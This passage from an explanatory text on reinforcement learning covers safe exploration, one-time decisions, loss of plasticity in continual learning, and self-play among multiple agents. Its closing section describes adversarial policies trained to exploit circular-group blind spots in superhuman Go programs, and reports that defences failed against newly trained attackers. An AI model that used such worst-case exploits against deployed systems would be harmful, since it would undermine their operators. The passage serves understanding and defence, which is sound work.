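A program that learns only from experience has to take a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous. A designer can state a limit as a hard constraint, but a program that doesn't yet know which actions break the limit will break it while finding out. Evidence of safety is also slow to collect. It takes about 3,000 accident-free runs to be 95% confident that a policy causes an accident in fewer than one run in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

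*Safe exploration* methods use prior knowledge to avoid some costly mistakes. The simplest restrict the learner to a range that experts already consider safe, as the cooling-plant operators did. Others add a backup controller. Before each action, a model checks whether the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards, and if not, the backup takes over. This protection depends on the model's accuracy, and a conservative model may rule out the actions the learner would gain most from.

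The randomised trial is medicine's form of safe exploration. It compares treatments that doctors already consider reasonable, and researchers can stop it early if one is clearly worse. Trial results are much more trustworthy than conclusions drawn from patient records, but each trial tests only two or three treatments, while a sepsis policy has 25 possible actions at every step.

Where engineers understand a system well enough, they can design the controller instead of training it. Some hospital ventilators use designed controllers that continuously adjust ventilation to the patient's measurements. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports a randomised trial of one such system in 1,201 patients. The system kept ventilation closer to recommended standards than conventional ventilation did, but it did not get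 patients off the ventilator sooner.

#### Decisions made only once

Some decisions never come up again, such as where a country should bury its nuclear waste. Trial and error compares the returns of many attempts, but here there is only one, and its result may arrive after everyone who chose the site has died. Even a quick result would be weak evidence of whether the choice was good. Suppose a plan was equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of success, or poor, with a 50% chance. A success would raise the probability that it was good from 50% to only 64%, and there would be no second decision in which to use that knowledge.

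If a program practises in a simulator, its choice depends on the simulator being accurate, and the single real outcome comes too late to check that. Planners instead compare options under several explicit models, learn what they can from similar cases elsewhere, and split the decision into smaller steps that they can reverse. This lets others see and challenge the assumptions. Nobody can say how often these methods lead to the best choice, because the rejected options are not tried.

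### When conditions change

A policy that is right when training ends can also be wrong a year later. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that hospital models get worse as treatments, record-keeping and the mix of patients change. Standard neural networks gradually become worse at learning, which makes it harder to fix this by continuing to train them.

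Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from the better-known problem of forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The researchers gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves, even though the later tasks were no harder. In a fuller version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2024, a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning showed the same decline when the friction of the ground kept changing.

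In such a network, some units stop responding to any input, the weights grow large, and many of the remaining units come to compute nearly the same thing. A new network starts with small, random, varied weights, and long training reduces that variety.

*Continual backpropagation* is a proposed remedy for the loss of plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. After each example, the algorithm resets a tiny fraction of the units that contribute least. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would reset about one unit every ten updates in a layer of 1,000. The reset unit starts with random incoming weights and no influence on the output, so the change barely disturbs what the network already does. In the researchers' tests, this appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely. A standard technique that keeps weights small also helped substantially.

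Later work has looked for the cause. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) shows that deep networks made only of linear parts do not lose plasticity, though they can represent only linear relationships, and proposes networks that keep some of this linear behaviour. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that attribute the loss of plasticity to dormant units, changes in curvature and a collapse in the network's spectrum, so researchers do not seem to have settled on one explanation.

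Even with its plasticity restored, a policy needs enough new data to adapt. If collecting that data takes a month and conditions change every week, the policy will always be out of date. Developers often retrain from scratch on recent data, which avoids the loss of plasticity but takes more computing. The walking program used less computing by updating a simple model every week. When developers can guess the range of future conditions, they can train across that range in advance, as the balloon researchers did with varied winds.

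### When other agents respond

Changing conditions are especially difficult when they come from other people or programs, which can adapt to the policy. The problem is most manageable in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. These games have a best strategy, meaning one that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees as many wins as losses on average.

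Self-play has a clear target strategy but does not always reach it. A program that only learns to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever. Poker programs avoid this by averaging over the strategies they played during training.

When agents' interests only partly conflict, there may be no single best policy. Suppose two agents each demand a share of $10, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. The best reply to a demand for $3 is to demand $7, and the best reply to a demand for $5 is to demand $5. Self-play could settle on either split. If an agent that learned to demand $7 then meets a separately trained agent that learned to demand $5, both get nothing, even though each learned the best reply to its training partners.

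Developers therefore use data about the partners a system will meet. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and break alliances. It planned its moves using a model of human play, and its training penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. The remedy is again to stay close to recorded behaviour, and it works only while the partners resemble those in the records.

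#### The Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Go is a two-player zero-sum game with exact rules and unlimited practice, so self-play should be at its most reliable there. The attack described earlier, which made KataGo misjudge circular groups of stones, shows that self-play can still leave large gaps in a program's play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained the attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. Although the attacker did not win by playing Go well, it also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training.

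KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with circular groups to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. In 2024, a team including several of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks used variations on the circular groups.

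The theoretical guarantee for zero-sum games applies to the exact best strategy, and self-play had produced only an approximation that played very well in the positions it usually met. Suppose a program blunders in a kind of position that comes up in one game in 1,000. Its average results will hardly suffer, but an opponent who can steer every game into that position can win every time. A win rate against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor measure of the worst case. Developers can find such weaknesses before release by training their own attackers, but in Go each repaired program still lost to the next attacker.
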